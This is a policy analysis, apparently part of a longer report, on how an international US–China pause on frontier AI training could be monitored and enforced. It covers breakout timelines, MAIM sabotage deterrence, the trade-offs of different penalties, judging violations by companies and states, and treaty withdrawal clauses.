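Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how the time to respond to a secret advance shrinks as a pause continues. Two countries pause, and the one that is six months behind considers advancing in secret. At first, 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As it catches up with the stopped leader, it has fewer new ideas to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If computing capacity doubles every six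 months, a secret advance that starts two years into the pause closes the same gap in 5.74 months.

A shorter warning requires closer monitoring, which is expensive. In Gan's example, deterring a breach costs more than the agreement is worth once the time to respond falls below 6.89 months. That happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Two countries with equal computing capacity have even less time, because the one that is six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months.

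Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario, and different assumptions would move the dates a lot. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, because a pause on training that lets both sides accumulate chips also lets both prepare to break it quickly. Gan applies the model to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for an American and Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last five years, much longer than 18.9 months. Limiting total computing capacity, as well as each training run, would slow both sides' preparations to break the pause.

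Joint benefits can slow it too. In the model, a verified commitment by both countries to keep up their safety research extends the agreement to 25.5 months, because each then has more to lose. A shared laboratory or access to jointly tested models could have a similar effect, and the other members could exclude a violator within days while losing little themselves. But they couldn't take back knowledge it had already gained, and losing access to the laboratory would matter little to a state that expected to overtake everyone soon. Exclusion is therefore a stronger threat against a member that depends on the others than against either of the two leaders.

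### Threats to disrupt a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM the penalty comes before the state has finished building a dangerous model, rather than in retaliation for an attack.

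Hendrycks and Khoja argue that large AI projects are vulnerable for now, since they need huge data centres and most developers have weak security. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke a response, to escalate in steps, and to add inspections over time. Deterrence could then grow into an agreement that states could enforce.

Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps that may each seem too minor to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, a co-author of Scher's draft treaty, objects that this process might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years. Either way, the threat depends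 on knowing what is happening inside a rival's project, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a different objection, that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 2 and would be worth 10, and sabotage would stop it 70% of the time. The expected result of trying is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, which is better than the 0 from giving up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting it and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a fair reply, but it implies that some states would go ahead.

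The most serious problem is escalation. A 2018 American policy document left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case they would never carry out a threatened attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say vague threats can still deter, and note that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Katzke and Futerman see the opposite danger, that a government facing a decisive threat would launch a limited attack and gamble that it would not escalate.

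Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that fear of a sudden shift in power could make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. Two countries might each believe they would win, partly because nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles.

Two proposals from RAND researchers would instead lower the stakes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making a country's AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, much as well-protected missiles made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. A country that could survive a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to strike first, and the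 slower penalties it imposed would still have some effect.

### Comparing the penalties

The table gives rough judgements of how each penalty would work against the United States or China.

| Penalty | Time to bite | Cost to the punisher | Would others impose it? | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | Years | High | Probably, in a mild form | Moderate |
| Refusing to sell chips | Months to years | Lost sales | Yes, but only suppliers can | Moderate |
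| Disabling chips remotely | Days, once the hardware exists | Low, unless the violator does the same | Probably | High if civilian services stop |
| Exclusion from shared benefits | Days to weeks | Low | Yes | Low |
| Resuming the race | Months | Return of the original danger | Yes | High |
| Sabotage or attack | Uncertain | Possible war | Doubtful | Very high |

Remote disabling is the only penalty on the list that is both fast enough to interrupt a run and unlikely to start a war, provided it spares civilian services. It is also the only one governments don't yet have. Until they do, an agreement would have to slow breakout, for instance by limiting how chips are connected, so that slower penalties have time to work.

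### Who would judge the United States or China?

In a treaty led by the United States and China, the most likely serious violators are also the leading judges of whether a breach has happened. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the two-member Executive Council invite other governments to its debates and show them secret evidence, but those governments can't vote. Both the accused and the accuser must also approve the members of an inspection team. The treaty's technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should at least prevent a dispute over the team's members while a training run continues.

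Neither country would sign a treaty that let its accuser impose penalties at will, so judges from other countries are the obvious alternative. In international arbitration, each side commonly names some of the judges, and those judges choose a chair. But both powers would pressure the judges' governments, and a full hearing could easily last longer than the training run.

The members could avoid much of this by attaching small, reversible penalties to facts that are hard to dispute. For example, a government that kept inspectors out for 48 hours, or couldn't account for 10,000 registered chips, would have to disconnect 10,000 of its other chips until it complied. Judges would rule only on heavier penalties. As with snapback, the first penalty would take effect unless the members agreed to stop it. A limit on how often each member could use the procedure would discourage frivolous accusations.

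A government could refuse to disconnect anything, but its refusal would be public and undeniable, which would make it easier for the other governments to justify stronger measures.

### When a company breaks the rules

The violator might also be a company, perhaps one that its own government wants to stop. Fining or sanctioning the state for the company's breach would be unfair, and would give the state a reason to hide it instead of reporting it.

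Local governments can undermine a national promise, as some did under China's air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017. In the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong, they under-reported emissions, switched off monitors and delayed enforcement because their officials' promotions depended on economic growth. Compliance improved once Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. Several provinces support local technology companies or data centres for the jobs and prestige they bring, and their officials might likewise delay an inspection of an AI company without any order from Beijing.

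Independent regulators, which *A Narrow Path* relies on, are unlikely to solve this in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. China's civilian nuclear industry offers a more realistic model. The agencies that oversee it aren't independent either, but they have technical expertise and work alongside IAEA inspectors. A treaty could require competence and outside access without requiring China to change its political system.

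The United States would have its own version of the problem because its wealthy companies operate in many countries. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second to run chips in a third. Under their draft, all three governments would have to stop it.

Domestic law can also punish a company much faster than a treaty can punish a state. Police can enter a building and arrest people without asking a foreign government. The draft requires each member to create an agency that penalises companies and researchers. It cites the fines and prison terms in America's 1946 law on atomic secrets. The prospect of a few years in prison may deter a chief executive more than sanctions deter a superpower.

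Governments could still use a company as a front, as the Soviet Union did when it hid weapons work inside a civilian drug company. Proving what officials knew could take years, so a simpler test would be whether the government acts by a deadline. After a credible report, it might have three days to halt the training run and admit inspectors, and two months to begin a prosecution. If it missed either deadline, other governments would treat the breach as the state's own rather than the company's. In either case, the illegal model and the chips that trained it would come under international control, since the danger is the same whoever built it.

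### Leaving before the penalty arrives

Any penalty in a treaty is limited by the right to leave. Canada escaped Kyoto's penalty by withdrawing, and notice periods vary widely.

| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| New START, Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| START (1991) | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement, nuclear weapons ban treaty | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |
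| AI agreement proposed by Finke | 4 months |
| AI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues | 12 months, and surrender of AI chips |

Finke chose a four-month notice period in case a country that had never joined obtained enough chips to catch up and started to build a data centre. Members would need to be free of the treaty by the time the data centre was finished. Four months is shorter than the notice in roughly seven out of ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on treaties, members of a treaty with no such clause generally can't leave unless they all consent or the right to leave is implied.

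A short notice period protects members against outsiders but also helps a member that plans to cheat. That member could announce its withdrawal, spend the four-month notice period building a data centre, and start training legally on the day it left. A penalty that took five months to agree would come too late, unless the treaty kept former members liable for what they did before leaving.

Scher and colleagues' draft closes this gap on paper. During its 12-month notice period, a departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It would have no right to replace them, and the remaining parties could still use force against it if it worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no precedent for such strict conditions.

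A small country might accept those terms, but the United States or China would be very unlikely to dismantle its AI industry on leaving a treaty, and nobody could force it to without risking a war. Locating some data centres in third countries, which Scher and colleagues mention as an option, would be more practical. The host government could seize the chips if their owner withdrew, so part of the penalty would not depend on the violator's cooperation. Each power would have to accept that risk before any dispute arose, and would probably do so only if its rival placed a similar share of its own chips abroad.
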